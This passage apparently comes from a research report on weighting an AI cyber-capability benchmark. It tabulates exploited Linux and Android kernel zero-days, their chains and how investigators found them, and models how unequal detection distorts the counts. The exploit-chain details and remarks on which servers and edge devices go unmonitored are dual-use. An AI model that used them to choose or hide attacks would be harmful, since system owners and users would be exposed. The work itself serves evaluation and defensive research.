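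The total of 17 is not final either. Stone's review of the following year revised the 2021 count from 58 zero-days to 69. At least two cases missing from the first count belong in the wide table. One is CVE-2021-30983, another flaw in IOMobileFrameBuffer. The other is CVE-2021-25369, an information leak in a Samsung kernel component, which appears in the index of root cause analyses that Stone (2020) started and Google later extended. Adding these two raises the wide total to 19. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024) also warned that their figures differed from those in earlier reports. A benchmark that uses such a table should therefore state the table's date and keep a copy.

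The count for Linux depends on whether cases are sorted by product or by code. Stone's review of 2021 records one in-the-wild zero-day for Linux since mid-2014. That figure leaves out flaws in upstream Linux that attackers used on Android phones, because the spreadsheet lists them under Android. Adding CVE-2019-2215, CVE-2021-0920 and CVE-2021-1048 brings the count to four. All three added cases involve phones, so there is still at most one case of an attack on Linux servers.

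### Flaws that Linux developers already knew about

The three upstream Linux flaws on Android also make it harder to define a zero-day, because Linux developers had seen all three before anyone caught attackers using them on phones.

The Binder flaw, CVE-2019-2215, has the clearest history. Stone writes that Google's syzbot system reported it to public mailing lists in November 2017. Developers fixed it in several kernel versions in February 2018. But Google never included the fix in a monthly Android security bulletin, and many phones already on sale, including the Pixel 2, did not receive it. Google's Android team later explained that neither the report nor the Linux fix had mentioned any security consequences. The team learned of them from Project Zero on 26 September 2019.

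CVE-2021-0920 is a use-after-free, a flaw in which the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it. According to Stone, developers found the flaw in September 2016, discussed it publicly and wrote a patch, but nobody submitted it. Linux developers fixed the flaw only in July 2021, after investigators had detected the exploit, and Android's bulletin followed in November. CVE-2021-1048 is an error in how the kernel tracks whether a file is still in use. Upstream Linux was vulnerable for only a few weeks, but Android did not have the fix until 14 months after Linux did.

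Read literally, the spreadsheet's own definition excludes all three flaws, because they were already public. Stone's review of 2022 explains that CVE-2019-2215 and CVE-2021-1048 were included because, before the attacks came to light, nobody had identified them as security problems that Android needed to patch. Under this reading, only the danger to phones had to be unknown. This makes sense from the owner's point of view, because the phone had no patch and its maker had no particular reason to provide one. Including CVE-2021-0920 is easier to defend, because it had no fix anywhere.

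Stone was less sure about CVE-2022-38181, a flaw in the Mali driver. A security researcher reported it to Android in July 2022, and Android's security team referred it to Arm, which released a fixed driver in October. Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG) found attackers using it in November, five months before Android's bulletin included the fix. Here the phone makers had an advisory with instructions to patch. Stone called such cases a "gray area" and asked readers how to track them. The first known use came after Arm's fix but before Android's, so the flaw counts as an exploited zero-day only if the zero-day period ends with Android's fix.

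Cases like these may well be common. Maar and colleagues examined firmware from 131 recent Android phones and found that 59% were exposed to at least one highly critical driver flaw that already had a fix. An attacker can save much of the effort of finding a new flaw by looking for such gaps.

Finding the Binder flaw did not require discovering a new weakness in Linux, which matters for benchmarks that test whether an AI system can discover unknown bugs. Stone identified the flaw from tips about the exploit, by comparing the Pixel 2 and Pixel 3 kernel code and noticing a fix that the older phone lacked. Attackers may have found it independently, but a careful reader of the public code history could have found it too. A test of finding missing fixes in a phone's kernel would resemble this case more closely than a test of finding new bugs in current Linux.

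Android therefore provides little evidence about the discovery of new kernel flaws. Of the three upstream Linux flaws known from Android attacks by the end of 2021, none was new to Linux developers, and none would clearly have counted as a "0-day" under kernelCTF's rules. Anyone building the table should record what upstream developers knew about each flaw at the time of the first known attack, and use only the flaws unknown to them when weighting a discovery test. Benchmarks such as ExploitGym, which give the agent the vulnerability at the start, can also use the other flaws.

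Sometimes only part of a flaw is already known. CVE-2023-0266 is a race condition (an error that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order) in ALSA, the Linux sound system. It affected both a read and a write operation. Jenkins found that an upstream change in March 2021 had fixed the write operation by accident. Nobody recognised that the change mattered for security, so it never reached the Android kernel, and attackers were exploiting the flaw on Samsung phones in December 2022. The read operation remained unpatched everywhere until January 2023. For a discovery test, "partly fixed upstream" describes this flaw more accurately than "known" or "unknown".

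### Vulnerabilities, chains and campaigns

The same attack can produce different counts depending on the unit. One chain that Charrier and colleagues observed combined flaws in Chrome (CVE-2025-5419), the Mali library (CVE-2025-6558) and the Linux kernel's timers (CVE-2025-38352). It adds three to a count of all vulnerabilities, but only one to a count of kernel vulnerabilities or of chains.

Long chains inflated GTIG's mobile count for 2025. A kernel table avoids part of this inflation because the Linux timer chain adds one row instead of three. But the kernel's share of mobile zero-days can still fall even if attackers exploit kernels as often as before. This happens if they need an extra flaw to get out of the browser, because each attack then adds another vulnerability outside the kernel.

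Other chains inflate the kernel count itself. The Samsung chain from December 2022 used five vulnerabilities, two in the browser and three in kernel drivers. Two of the driver flaws, CVE-2023-0266 in ALSA and CVE-2023-26083 in the Mali driver, were zero-days. The third was CVE-2022-22706, which Arm had patched 11 months earlier but Samsung had not yet patched. The chain therefore adds three to a count of kernel vulnerabilities but two to a count of kernel zero-days.

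Flaws and device compromises are easy to confuse when quoting other people's figures. Maar and colleagues cite Google's review of 2023 as attributing four out of five device compromises to GPU drivers and one to the core Linux kernel. Five flaws in the table further down have 2023 identifiers, and they divide in the same way, with four in GPU drivers and one in ALSA. If Google meant these five, they are not five separate compromises, because the ALSA flaw and one GPU flaw come from the Samsung chain.

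Some vulnerabilities are hard to treat as separate cases. Qualcomm fixed CVE-2021-1905 and CVE-2021-1906 at the same time, and both are labelled "exploited in the wild". Hawkes, who analysed the first for Project Zero, writes that the second is "not directly useful by itself" and probably related to CVE-2020-11261. The three Adreno cases from 2021 may therefore yield only two useful exploitation tasks.

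Variants cause a similar problem over time. Stone found that 17 of the 41 zero-days from 2022 were variants of flaws that were already public. For example, Microsoft's fix for the Windows flaw CVE-2021-1732 was incomplete, and attackers found a way around it, which became CVE-2022-21882. It is correct to count these as two vulnerabilities, but two benchmark tasks based on them may test nearly the same skill.

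Counting by campaign (one attacker's operation against a set of targets) reduces the numbers further. Stone's review of 2021 includes five zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, but attackers used them in only two campaigns. A single vulnerability can also be used in several campaigns. The Hacker News (2021) reported allegations that both the Israeli spyware company NSO Group and an attacker called SideWinder had used the Binder flaw.

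For a benchmark, the vulnerability is usually the most practical unit, because each task normally contains one. The table should also have columns for the chain, the campaign and any earlier flaw of which the case is a variant. The builder can then regroup the cases for the error calculations without researching them again. Investigators often recover only part of a chain, so if no chain is recorded for a case, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "used alone".

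### Linux and Android cases from 2022 to 2025

Extending the table past 2021 means relying on scattered case reports, and the evidence that attackers used each flaw is uneven. Sometimes investigators have the exploit itself. For the Binder flaw, Google instead had a description of what NSO was said to be selling, and Stone identified a bug that matched every detail. Project Zero considered it highly likely that attackers were using an exploit for that bug. This is good evidence, but the table should distinguish it from a captured sample.

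A vendor's label of a flaw as exploited can also be doubtful or later withdrawn. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* gives a browser example of each. Stone doubted that attackers had exploited CVE-2020-6820 in Firefox, because nobody had found a practical way to do it, but she kept it in the spreadsheet because Mozilla had reported exploitation in its advisory. Microsoft labelled CVE-2020-0968 as exploited and withdrew the label the next day. Anyone building the table should keep doubtful cases, mark them as uncertain, and recheck advisories for revisions.

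The kernel flaw CVE-2020-11261 deserves such a mark. A researcher from GitHub Security Lab had reported it, and Android's January 2021 bulletin included the patch, but Google didn't reveal until March that attackers were exploiting it. Project Zero counted it as a zero-day. The attacks may well have begun before January, but the dates alone don't establish that. The evidence is better for the four graphics flaws in the May 2021 bulletin, because Threatpost quotes Stone confirming that attackers had exploited them in the wild as zero-days.

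The table below uses the wide definition and takes most of its bug classes from Google's index of root cause analyses. A double free releases the same piece of memory twice, and an out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside the memory set aside for an object. "Analysed" means the index includes a root cause analysis of the case.

| CVE | Component | Bug class | Devices | Known chain | Evidence and status |
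|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-22706, also CVE-2021-39793 | Mali GPU driver | Read-only memory made writable | Pixel 6, Samsung phones | Samsung chain, December 2022 | Exploits found; counted as a zero-day for 2022, n-day in the Samsung chain |
| CVE-2022-22265 | Samsung driver for an AI processor | Double free | Samsung phones | Unknown | Analysed |
| CVE-2022-38181 | Mali GPU driver | Not given by Stone | Android phones with Mali GPUs | Unknown | Exploit found after Arm's fix; **uncertain as a zero-day** |
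| CVE-2023-0266 | Linux sound system (ALSA) | Race condition | Samsung phones | Samsung chain, December 2022 | Exploit found; partly fixed upstream |
| CVE-2023-26083 | Mali GPU driver | Information leak | Samsung phones | Samsung chain, December 2022 | Exploit found |
| CVE-2023-4211 | Mali GPU driver | Use-after-free | Android phones with Mali GPUs | Unknown | Analysed |
| CVE-2023-33106 | Adreno GPU driver | Out-of-bounds access | Android phones with Adreno GPUs | With CVE-2024-0519 and CVE-2025-27038 | Chain observed by GTIG |
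| CVE-2023-33107 | Adreno GPU driver | Integer overflow | Android phones with Adreno GPUs | Unknown | Analysed |
| One of six flaws found in 2024 | Qualcomm driver for a signal processor | To be confirmed | Android phones with Qualcomm chips | Unknown | Crash logs, then a report from TAG; **identity to be confirmed** |
| CVE-2024-44068 | Samsung driver for image scaling | Use-after-free | Samsung phones | Unknown | Analysed |
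| CVE-2025-38352 | Linux timers | Not given by GTIG | Devices with Mali GPUs | With CVE-2025-5419 and CVE-2025-6558 | Chain observed by GTIG |

The flaw in the first row has two identifiers. Beer (2022) describes an exploit for it on Google's Pixel 6 phone under CVE-2021-39793, while the reports on the Samsung chain use CVE-2022-22706. A program that counts distinct CVE numbers would count the flaw twice. The flaw was also an n-day by the time TAG found the Samsung chain, so a table organised by attack would need two rows with different labels.

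The signal processor case began with less evidence than the others. Jenkins (2024) explains that TAG received logs of kernel crashes caused by an exploit. The logs led researchers to examine one Qualcomm driver, where they found six vulnerabilities in two and a half months. TAG reported one of the six as exploited. The other five don't belong in the table because nobody has shown that attackers used them.

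Of the 11 cases, six are in GPU drivers, three in other drivers from Samsung or Qualcomm, and two in upstream Linux. The narrow definition would keep only the last two. A builder whose only strata are Android graphics and Linux could easily overlook the three cases in other drivers. Maar and colleagues found 11 kinds of driver besides GPU drivers that ordinary apps could reach, including ones for signal processors, image decoding and AI chips. They reconstructed 50 known vulnerabilities in seven of those kinds. A stratum for "other phone drivers" would cover this part of the kernel.

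The table is certainly incomplete, especially for 2024 and 2025. Google's index includes only cases with a published analysis, and GTIG names only some of the vulnerabilities in its totals. A fuller list would include flaws marked as exploited in the monthly bulletins from Android, Qualcomm, Arm and Samsung. The chip makers' bulletins alone are not enough. Stone found that in 2021 Android's bulletins marked the Qualcomm and Arm flaws as exploited, while the companies' own advisories did not.

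All 11 cases involve phones or devices with mobile graphics chips, and none involves a Linux server. CISA's catalogue could supply some candidates for server cases. Three of the Linux flaws CISA added in 2026 have identifiers from the period (CVE-2022-0492, CVE-2025-39682 and CVE-2025-39964). None of them has a dated attack, so they belong in a separate list until better evidence appears. Adding them to the table would raise upstream Linux's share from 18% (2 of 11 cases) to 36% (5 of 14).

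## Finding out who detected each case and which systems go unwatched

Attackers may prefer phones to Linux servers, as the table for 2022 to 2025 suggests, or investigators may examine phones more often. To judge which is true, a benchmark builder has to find out who first noticed each attack and which other systems that person could have seen. Security advisories help only a little, because they usually credit whoever reported a flaw without explaining how the report came about.

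### Phones that people bring to investigators

Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) draws on the organisation's examination of phones belonging to two dozen activists and journalists in Serbia. One of the journalists, Slaviša Milanov, left his phone at a police station's reception in February 2024 at officers' request. When he got it back, its data and wi-fi were turned off. He knew this could be a sign of hacking and asked Amnesty's Security Lab to check. The lab found spyware, and traces showing that someone had unlocked the phone with a product from Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools extract data from phones.

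The same research led to a kernel case. The lab found that a Cellebrite exploit for an unknown Android flaw had left logs on a protest organiser's phone. Google's researchers received six kernel crash logs but no copy of the exploit. Jenkins writes that identifying a flaw from crash logs alone ranges from "highly plausible to impossible". He gave up on that approach and reviewed the driver's code instead. Amnesty identifies the flaw as CVE-2024-43047, which settles the table's unconfirmed entry for a Qualcomm signal processor driver.

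A second Cellebrite exploit appears in Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025). The lab first saw traces of it in mid-2024, in a case outside Serbia, and shared the evidence with Google's TAG. Benoît Sevens of TAG then identified three flaws in Linux drivers for USB devices:

- CVE-2024-53104, an out-of-bounds write in the webcam driver
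- CVE-2024-53197, an out-of-bounds access in the sound card driver
- CVE-2024-50302, a leak of kernel memory through the touchpad driver

In January 2025 the lab examined the phone of a 23-year-old student whom Serbian security officers had detained on 25 December. He had switched it off before handing it over. The logs showed someone turning it on at 20:01, connecting a device consistent with Cellebrite's hardware at 20:24, gaining full control four minutes later and unlocking the screen at 20:37.

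The evidence for the attack is very good, but the evidence for each flaw is weaker. The logs listed the USB devices that Cellebrite's hardware had imitated. Linux chooses a driver based on the device, so the list pointed to particular kernel code. Amnesty International could not tell whether every imitated device played a part in the successful attack. It notes that phones often log too little to identify a flaw afterward and calls the three flaws "likely exploited", so a table of kernel cases should keep the word "likely".

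The table for 2022 to 2025 doesn't include these three flaws. Adding them raises upstream Linux from 2 of 11 cases (18%) to 5 of 14 (36%), so one lab's work on one company's product can double a stratum's share of the cases. The three flaws are also better evidence about the discovery of new bugs than the upstream Linux flaws in the 2021 table, which Linux developers had already seen. Developers fixed at least two of the three USB flaws only in November 2024, months after the lab found the first traces.

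This route depends on the owner getting the phone back, suspecting something and knowing whom to ask. Amnesty International believes that the spyware on Milanov's phone targeted dozens of devices, and possibly hundreds, far more than the lab found infected. Publicity also affects which cases are found, and the student's phone reached the lab a month after the report on Serbia came out. Even a careful examination can miss an attack, because Cellebrite's tool can delete its own logs or avoid creating them, according to the SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade organisation that supported Amnesty's research.

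Still, examining activists' phones uncovers many zero-days. Amnesty International reports that work with civil society researchers, from Amnesty itself and Citizen Lab, uncovered at least six exploited zero-days in about six months. GTIG counted nine zero-days in mobile operating systems in all of 2024. The periods and products don't match exactly, but a handful of people examining these phones evidently provide much of what we know about attacks on phones.

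### Other ways a kernel exploit comes to light

Threat-intelligence teams follow particular attackers over long periods, so a lead about one spyware seller can turn up several exploits. The chain that ended in CVE-2025-38352, the flaw in the Linux timers, was probably discovered this way. Charrier and colleagues report that GTIG observed the chain, but they don't name the attacker or say how the team obtained it.

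On Windows, security companies can install software that watches what other programs do. In her review of 2019, Stone credits Kaspersky, which sells such software, with finding three flaws in Win32k (CVE-2019-0797, CVE-2019-0859 and CVE-2019-1458). She doesn't explain how Kaspersky found them, though security software likely played a part.

Outside companies find it much harder to detect exploits on phones. iOS and Android isolate apps from one another, which protects users but also keeps a security app from seeing what other apps do. Stone counted 11 zero-days in Microsoft products in 2019 and only three on phones, one of them on Android. She attributed the gap mainly to detection and wrote that nobody could claim in good faith that attackers hit Windows 11 times as often as Android. As evidence of demand for phone exploits, she cited the exploit broker Zerodium, which said they sold for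 at least twice as much as comparable desktop exploits. The higher price may also reflect how hard phone exploits are to make, but buyers would be unlikely to pay it for exploits they didn't intend to use.

Operating system makers have another advantage over outsiders because devices send them telemetry (crash reports and other data about how the software is running). A chart in Stone's review of 2021 shows vendors finding two zero-days in their own products in 2017, four in 2019, five in 2020 and 17 in 2021, of which ten were at Microsoft and seven at Google. The chart doesn't separate out kernel flaws or distinguish telemetry from other sources, such as a customer's complaint, so it doesn't document any kernel zero-day found through telemetry.

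The figure of four for 2019 also conflicts with the earlier review, which lists only one discovery by the product's vendor. Much of the difference may come from how Google's discoveries were counted. Its researchers found a flaw in Chrome and the Binder flaw in Android that year, and counting both as vendor finds would raise the earlier review's count from one to three. A table that records "found by the vendor" needs a rule about whether a company's research teams count as the vendor.

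Researchers also find exploits in files that people upload to malware repositories. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded several suspicious images to VirusTotal, a service that scans files and lets researchers search them. After a lead from Meta, GTIG found that the images exploited a flaw in an image library on Samsung phones. The flaw wasn't in the kernel, and GTIG has not confirmed that attackers used it as a zero-day. Charrier and colleagues describe no kernel exploit found this way. One reason may be that a kernel exploit often arrives late in a chain, when the victim no longer has a suspicious file to upload.

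The best-documented case without an exploit sample is still the Binder flaw, CVE-2019-2215, which Stone identified from a description of NSO Group's product. Google received the description in late summer 2019, and Stone first settled on the wrong bug. After finding the right one, she checked about 25 other changes to the Binder code, and none matched every detail. She argues that investigators can often infer exploitation from this kind of evidence.

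This was the only Android zero-day in Project Zero's records from mid-2014 to the end of 2019. No exploit sample for an Android zero-day became public in that time. If nobody had passed on the information about NSO's product, the records would have had no entry for Android's kernel for more than five years, and a benchmark builder might have concluded that attackers ignored it.

Leaks of attackers' files are rarer, but they can reveal exploits that nobody had detected. Gaynor, in *Known unknowns*, points to the Hacking Team files and the Equation Group tools that the Shadow Brokers published. Both contained exploits that attackers had used for long periods without anyone discovering them. Gaynor also quotes a study in which the research institute RAND interviewed exploit developers, none of whom believed that a customer's use of an exploit had led to its discovery. The leaks support the developers'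 account, though developers have a commercial reason to say this and may not know why a vendor fixed a particular bug.

### Recording the route

The name of the reporter is a poor substitute for the route. Qualcomm credited CVE-2024-43047 to Jenkins of Project Zero and Conghui Wang of Amnesty, according to TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack*. Someone working from the first name alone would attribute the case to Google's code reviewers, although it began with an activist's phone. The table should have separate columns for the first sign of an attack, the person who identified the flaw and the evidence. Entries for the cases discussed so far could look like this:

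| Kernel case | First sign of an attack | Who reported or identified the flaw | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-2215 (Binder) | Information about an NSO product | Stone | Marketing material that matched one bug; no sample |
| CVE-2019-0797, CVE-2019-0859 and CVE-2019-1458 (Win32k) | Not stated | Kaspersky | Not stated |
| At least five Android flaws from 2021 | Unknown | Anonymous reporters | Android's label |
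| CVE-2024-43047 (Qualcomm driver) | Logs on a Serbian activist's phone | Jenkins and Wang | Crash logs; no sample |
| CVE-2024-53104, CVE-2024-53197 and CVE-2024-50302 (USB drivers) | Logs on a phone outside Serbia | Sevens | Device and crash logs; each flaw "likely" |
| CVE-2025-38352 (Linux timers) | Not stated | Not stated | Chain observed by GTIG |

The anonymous reports account for at least five of the seven Android cases from 2021, so nobody outside the companies involved can trace how most of those cases were detected. The public learned of these attacks only because Android had just begun to label flaws as exploited.

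### A few people find many of the cases

In 2019, Clément Lecigne of TAG received credit for seven zero-days across iOS, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Windows. Kaspersky was second with four. Stone gives the year's total as 20 in most places but as 21 when she discusses Lecigne. His share is 35% of 20 or 33% of 21. Adding Kaspersky's four brings the share to 55% or 52%, so two organisations accounted for more than half of the cases with either total.

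Detection is at least as concentrated among the Windows kernel cases. Six of the 2019 zero-days were in Win32k. Kaspersky detected three of them and Lecigne one, so if neither had been looking, the year's Win32k count would have fallen to two without any change in what attackers were doing. Hiring, a new detection tool or a researcher's change of job can affect the counts in a small kernel table just as much.

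Stone counted 9 credited reporters for 2019, 10 for 2020 and 20 for 2021. She calls the number of reporters "a very rough measure". Zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, but the number per reporter rose only from 2.5 to 2.9. This fits her view that the jump came mainly from better detection and disclosure, but doesn't prove it, because a real increase in attacks would also give more people something to find.

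A case credited to several investigators may have been detected only once. Amnesty's lab, TAG and Project Zero all worked on the Qualcomm flaw, but TAG and Project Zero became involved because Amnesty's lab passed on its logs. Any method that estimates missed cases from the overlap between investigators would give badly wrong estimates if it treated these as independent detections.

### Which attackers investigators could name

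GTIG attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted for 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). GTIG linked 18 of these to commercial spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, with both figures including likely attributions. Charrier and colleagues attribute the remaining nine to financially motivated groups.

GTIG attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups for the first time since it began tracking. The difference was three cases, and another 48 zero-days have no attribution. The order would reverse if state groups were behind four more of those 48 than spyware vendors were. The categories also reflect who supplied the exploit more than who wanted the information. Lecigne told The Record that most of the spyware companies his team tracks sell mainly to nation-states.

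Spyware vendors and state groups attack different systems, so comparing their zero-day counts depends on which systems investigators examine. Spyware vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, and some of their victims are activists and journalists whose phones Amnesty and Citizen Lab examine. State groups used just over half of their attributed zero-days on security appliances and edge devices, the firewalls, routers and similar machines that connect an organisation to the internet. Hardly anyone can inspect these machines the way Amnesty and Citizen Lab inspect phones.

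GTIG doesn't break the attributions down by kernel and non-kernel flaws. For the Android part of a reference distribution, the known kernel cases are probably fairly good evidence of what spyware and phone-unlocking companies do, at least where their targets have access to a forensic lab. They are much weaker evidence about a state group that attacks officials' phones, because the officials' governments may not publish what they find.

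### Why servers and network devices yield few cases

Project Zero had recorded only one Linux zero-day by the end of 2021, presumably CVE-2016-5195, which Stone mentions in her review of 2019. The team had recorded none in cloud services, processors, Wi-Fi chips or basebands, the components that run a phone's radio connection. Stone was confident that attackers wanted to break into Linux and other systems with few or no recorded cases. Her reasons were the systems' many users, job advertisements for people with the necessary skills, and conversations with researchers who build exploits.

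Sparse monitoring is the most direct explanation. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their office computers to record activity and flag anything suspicious. Most edge devices don't have it, and Charrier and colleagues write that this makes it hard to notice an attack or collect evidence afterwards. They counted 14 zero-days in edge devices for 2025 and say the figure "likely underrepresents the true scale of activity".

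GTIG reports that espionage groups linked to China concentrate on edge and networking devices that are hard to monitor, which lets them stay in a network for a long time. A low chance of detection can therefore attract more attacks. If so, the systems with the fewest recorded cases per attack may also be among those that capable attackers target most.

Kernel exploits are especially easy to miss because much of the evidence is in memory, and a restart erases it unless the system has saved a crash record. Routers and other embedded devices often have little room for such records. Operators may simply restart a server that crashes, and cloud operators routinely delete and replace virtual machines. In the Qualcomm case, six crash logs survived on a phone, somebody suspected an attack, and two organisations spent months on the logs. An unexplained crash on one of a company's thousands of servers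 would rarely get that much attention.

Investigations can also stop before they reach the kernel flaw. After a break-in, a company needs to know how the attacker got in, close that route and restore its systems. It may care less about how the attacker then gained full control of one machine, especially if it plans to reinstall that machine anyway. The resulting public report would describe a flaw in a web application or a firewall but omit any kernel flaw.

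A case from outside the kernel shows how a step of an attack can be missing from the public record. In 2021, attackers used CVE-2021-42321 against Microsoft's Exchange mail server. The flaw works only for someone who has already logged in, and the public record doesn't show how the attackers did that. Stone concluded that they must have had at least one more zero-day, although nobody disclosed one. They might have used a stolen password instead.

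### Whether server attackers need a kernel zero-day

The rival explanation is that server attackers seldom use kernel zero-days because easier methods work. An attacker inside a phone app usually needs a kernel flaw to get much further, but a flaw in server software can give direct access to valuable data because the software already handles that data. Some server flaws also give attackers high privileges from the start. CVE-2021-26857, one of the 2021 Exchange flaws, let them run code as SYSTEM, one of the most powerful accounts on a Windows machine.

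Attackers who do need more privileges can often get them outside the kernel. Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit chain against SonicWall's remote-access appliances that GTIG collected in late 2025. The chain used flaws that already had patches to get in and run commands, then a zero-day in a small management service written in Python to gain full control, so the attackers didn't need a kernel zero-day to escalate their privileges.

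Public kernel flaws are another cheap option. Copy Fail's discoverers reported it to the Linux security team on 23 March 2026, developers added a fix on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April. By the next day, according to a UCLA notice (2026), a working exploit was available that reliably gave full control on every Linux distribution tested, and attacks had already been reported. An attacker with an ordinary account on an unpatched server had little reason to pay for a secret flaw that did the same thing.

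CISA's catalogue also shows that attackers use known kernel flaws. Its additions in 2026 include the old container escape CVE-2022-0492 and the already public CVE-2026-53362, which Rewterz's *CISA Warns of Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw* (2026) places in the code for the IPv6 network protocol. But the catalogue cannot show that attackers rarely use unknown flaws, because an undetected zero-day has no CVE identifier to list.

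The best evidence for separating the two explanations would be a count of how attackers gained full control in investigated Linux break-ins, including the cases in which investigators couldn't tell. If old flaws, stolen passwords and careless settings explained nearly all the break-ins, kernel zero-days would probably be rare on servers. If many break-ins on fully patched machines remained unexplained, kernel zero-days could be much more common.

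Published incident-response findings come close to this but don't provide it. Charrier and colleagues report that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into a network in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing. That somewhat weakens the idea that attackers can do everything with stolen passwords. But the finding combines old and new flaws, and it covers how attackers got in, whereas they usually use a kernel flaw only after that.

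Investigators of the Fragnesia attacks on Palo Alto Networks firewalls did look further, and they identified the kernel flaw. So kernel exploitation does happen on edge devices, and investigators can recognise it when they have the machine and the time. Because the flaw was already public, the case also supports the argument that attackers can manage without a kernel zero-day. One campaign cannot show how common either situation is.

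Operators could test the explanations by recording kernel activity on a large group of servers that had no such monitoring before. If poor detection explains the lack of reported cases, the new monitoring should start to find unknown kernel exploits. If attackers don't need such exploits, it should find mainly known flaws and misused accounts. Operators with old logs could also search them for earlier use of each newly disclosed flaw, such as Copy Fail.

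Leaked attack tools would be useful because a flaw's presence in them doesn't depend on anyone detecting an attack. Finding kernel zero-days for Linux servers in several independent leaks would be strong evidence that the public counts are incomplete. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the counts are complete, since each leak shows only what a single group or seller had.

For ordinary servers, the evidence currently favours the explanation that attackers don't need kernel zero-days, because they demonstrably use public kernel flaws, sometimes within a day. GTIG has good reason to think that many attacks on edge devices go unseen, however, though the SonicWall chain is a reason not to assume that those attacks used kernel zero-days. A benchmark builder should record the number of kernel zero-days used against Linux servers as unknown. Entering zero would treat the lack of need as proven,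 and copying the phone figures would ignore that explanation.

### Bug classes that are easier to recognise

Detection can also favour some kinds of bug over others on the same system. Stone classed 63% of the 2019 zero-days as memory corruption, in which a program damages or misuses its own memory. In 2021 the share was 67% (39 of 58). She suspected the true share might be lower, because memory corruption is easier to detect than a logic flaw, where the code works as written but its design is unsafe.

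She argues that memory corruption looks much the same from one decade to the next, so investigators know what to search for, whereas each logic flaw depends on the design of one particular component. She also argues that memory corruption exploits tend to be less reliable, which gives investigators much more to find than an exploit that works every time. In the kernel, a failed attempt can crash the whole device and leave a log, which is how the Qualcomm case began.

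Copy Fail, a logic flaw with a reliable exploit, became known because researchers found and published it, not because somebody caught an attacker using it. If an attacker had been using it quietly before 2026, there might well have been no crash to investigate.

The known phone cases fit Stone's argument but don't prove it. Eight of the 11 cases from 2022 to 2025 have a known bug class. Of those eight, only CVE-2022-22706, which made read-only memory writable, is arguably a logic flaw. The others are memory errors, an information leak and a race condition. Kernels are written largely in C, which makes memory errors easy, so the known cases could also roughly reflect the true mix of exploited bugs. Stone notes that public research shows attackers can still succeed with familiar kinds of bug most of the time, although she would expect a few more surprises than the data contain.

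GTIG's review of 2025 puts memory corruption at about 35% of zero-days, down from 67%. Use-after-free flaws remained a leading choice in kernels and browsers, but GTIG also counts many enterprise products, in which attackers can often inject commands instead. Charrier and colleagues write that logic and design flaws are harder for vendors to find in their products. Noticing an attack that uses such a flaw is a separate problem, but either difficulty would keep logic flaws out of the count.

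Comparing bug classes across detection routes would be a fairer test of Stone's suspicion. Crash logs are more likely to reveal memory corruption than other bugs, while leaked documents should reveal bugs largely regardless of type. If logic flaws made up a larger share of the cases found through leaks, that would support her suspicion. The Binder flaw was found through information about a product and was a use-after-free, which is slight evidence against it. One case is far too few to decide the question, but adding a column for the detection route to the table would make the comparison possible.

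Benchmarks may share this bias. Syzbot, the source of part of ExploitGym's kernel set, is best at finding bugs that cause a crash or a memory error. If the in-the-wild cases were also disproportionately discovered through crashes, the two sets will resemble each other for that reason alone. A close match in bug classes would then be weak evidence that the benchmark resembles real attacks, and an AI system's skill with flaws like Copy Fail could go almost untested.

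## Correcting for unequal detection

A benchmark builder who believes that investigators catch phone exploits more easily than server exploits will want to adjust the counts. This requires detection rates, and none appear to have been published for kernel cases. Most statistical methods for correcting unequal detection need either more cases than a kernel table has or observers who worked separately.

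### A model of the recorded count

For each stratum, the number of cases a dataset should contain on average is:

expected count = cases used × detection probability × disclosure probability

"Cases used" means the zero-days that attackers used in that stratum over the period. The detection probability is the chance that someone able to identify a zero-day notices it, and the disclosure probability is the chance that a detected case is then publicly labeled as exploited. The model assumes that each case meets the dataset's inclusion rules.

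The disclosure probability can be well below one. Stone writes that people sometimes report an exploited flaw without mentioning the attacks. She was surprised that vendors got credit for so few of the 2019 discoveries, given how much data they collect from their own products. She suggested that they either weren't looking for zero-days or were finding them and keeping quiet. The first would lower the detection probability and the second the disclosure probability, but we can't tell which happened from the public list alone.

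We can estimate only the product of the three factors from the counts. An expected count of 10 could come from 20 cases with a combined detection and disclosure rate of 50%, from 50 cases at 20%, or from 500 at 2%. Stone points out that if all defenders stopped looking, it could appear that nobody was exploiting zero-days. Trends have the same problem. Her yearly totals from 2015 to 2017 were 28, 25 and 22, which could reflect either steady attacks and steady detection or more attacks and worse detection.

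Suppose attackers use 50 kernel zero-days on phones and 50 on servers. Investigators detect 20% of the phone cases and 2% of the server cases, and they publish everything they detect. The expected record is 10 phone cases and 1 server case, so an even split looks like 91% to 9%.

Detection rates of 50% and 5% would produce the same distorted split, because the shares depend only on the ratio between the two rates. Someone who needs only the shares can therefore estimate how many times more likely a case on a phone is to reach the list, without knowing either rate. The total number of hidden cases is harder to estimate because it depends on the rates themselves.

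### Dividing each count by its detection probability

Survey statisticians correct for unequal sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each count by the probability that a case enters the sample. If a survey interviews one in ten city households and one in a hundred rural ones, each rural household in the sample stands for a hundred. The method works well for surveys because the organisers set those probabilities and therefore know them.

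In the phone and server example, the method correctly gives 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 phone cases and 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 server cases. But this calculation uses the expected counts, and a real record can differ from them by chance. When the expected count is 1 and cases are independent, there is a 37% chance of seeing no server cases, a 37% chance of seeing one, an 18% chance of seeing two and an 8% chance of seeing more. Each recorded server case counts as 50, so recording zero, one or two gives an estimated server total of 0, 50 or 100. If the phone estimate stays at 50, the estimated server share is 0%, 50% or 67%.

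The estimated server total equals the true total when averaged over many hypothetical records, but the builder has only one record and is as likely to estimate zero servers as to get the right answer.

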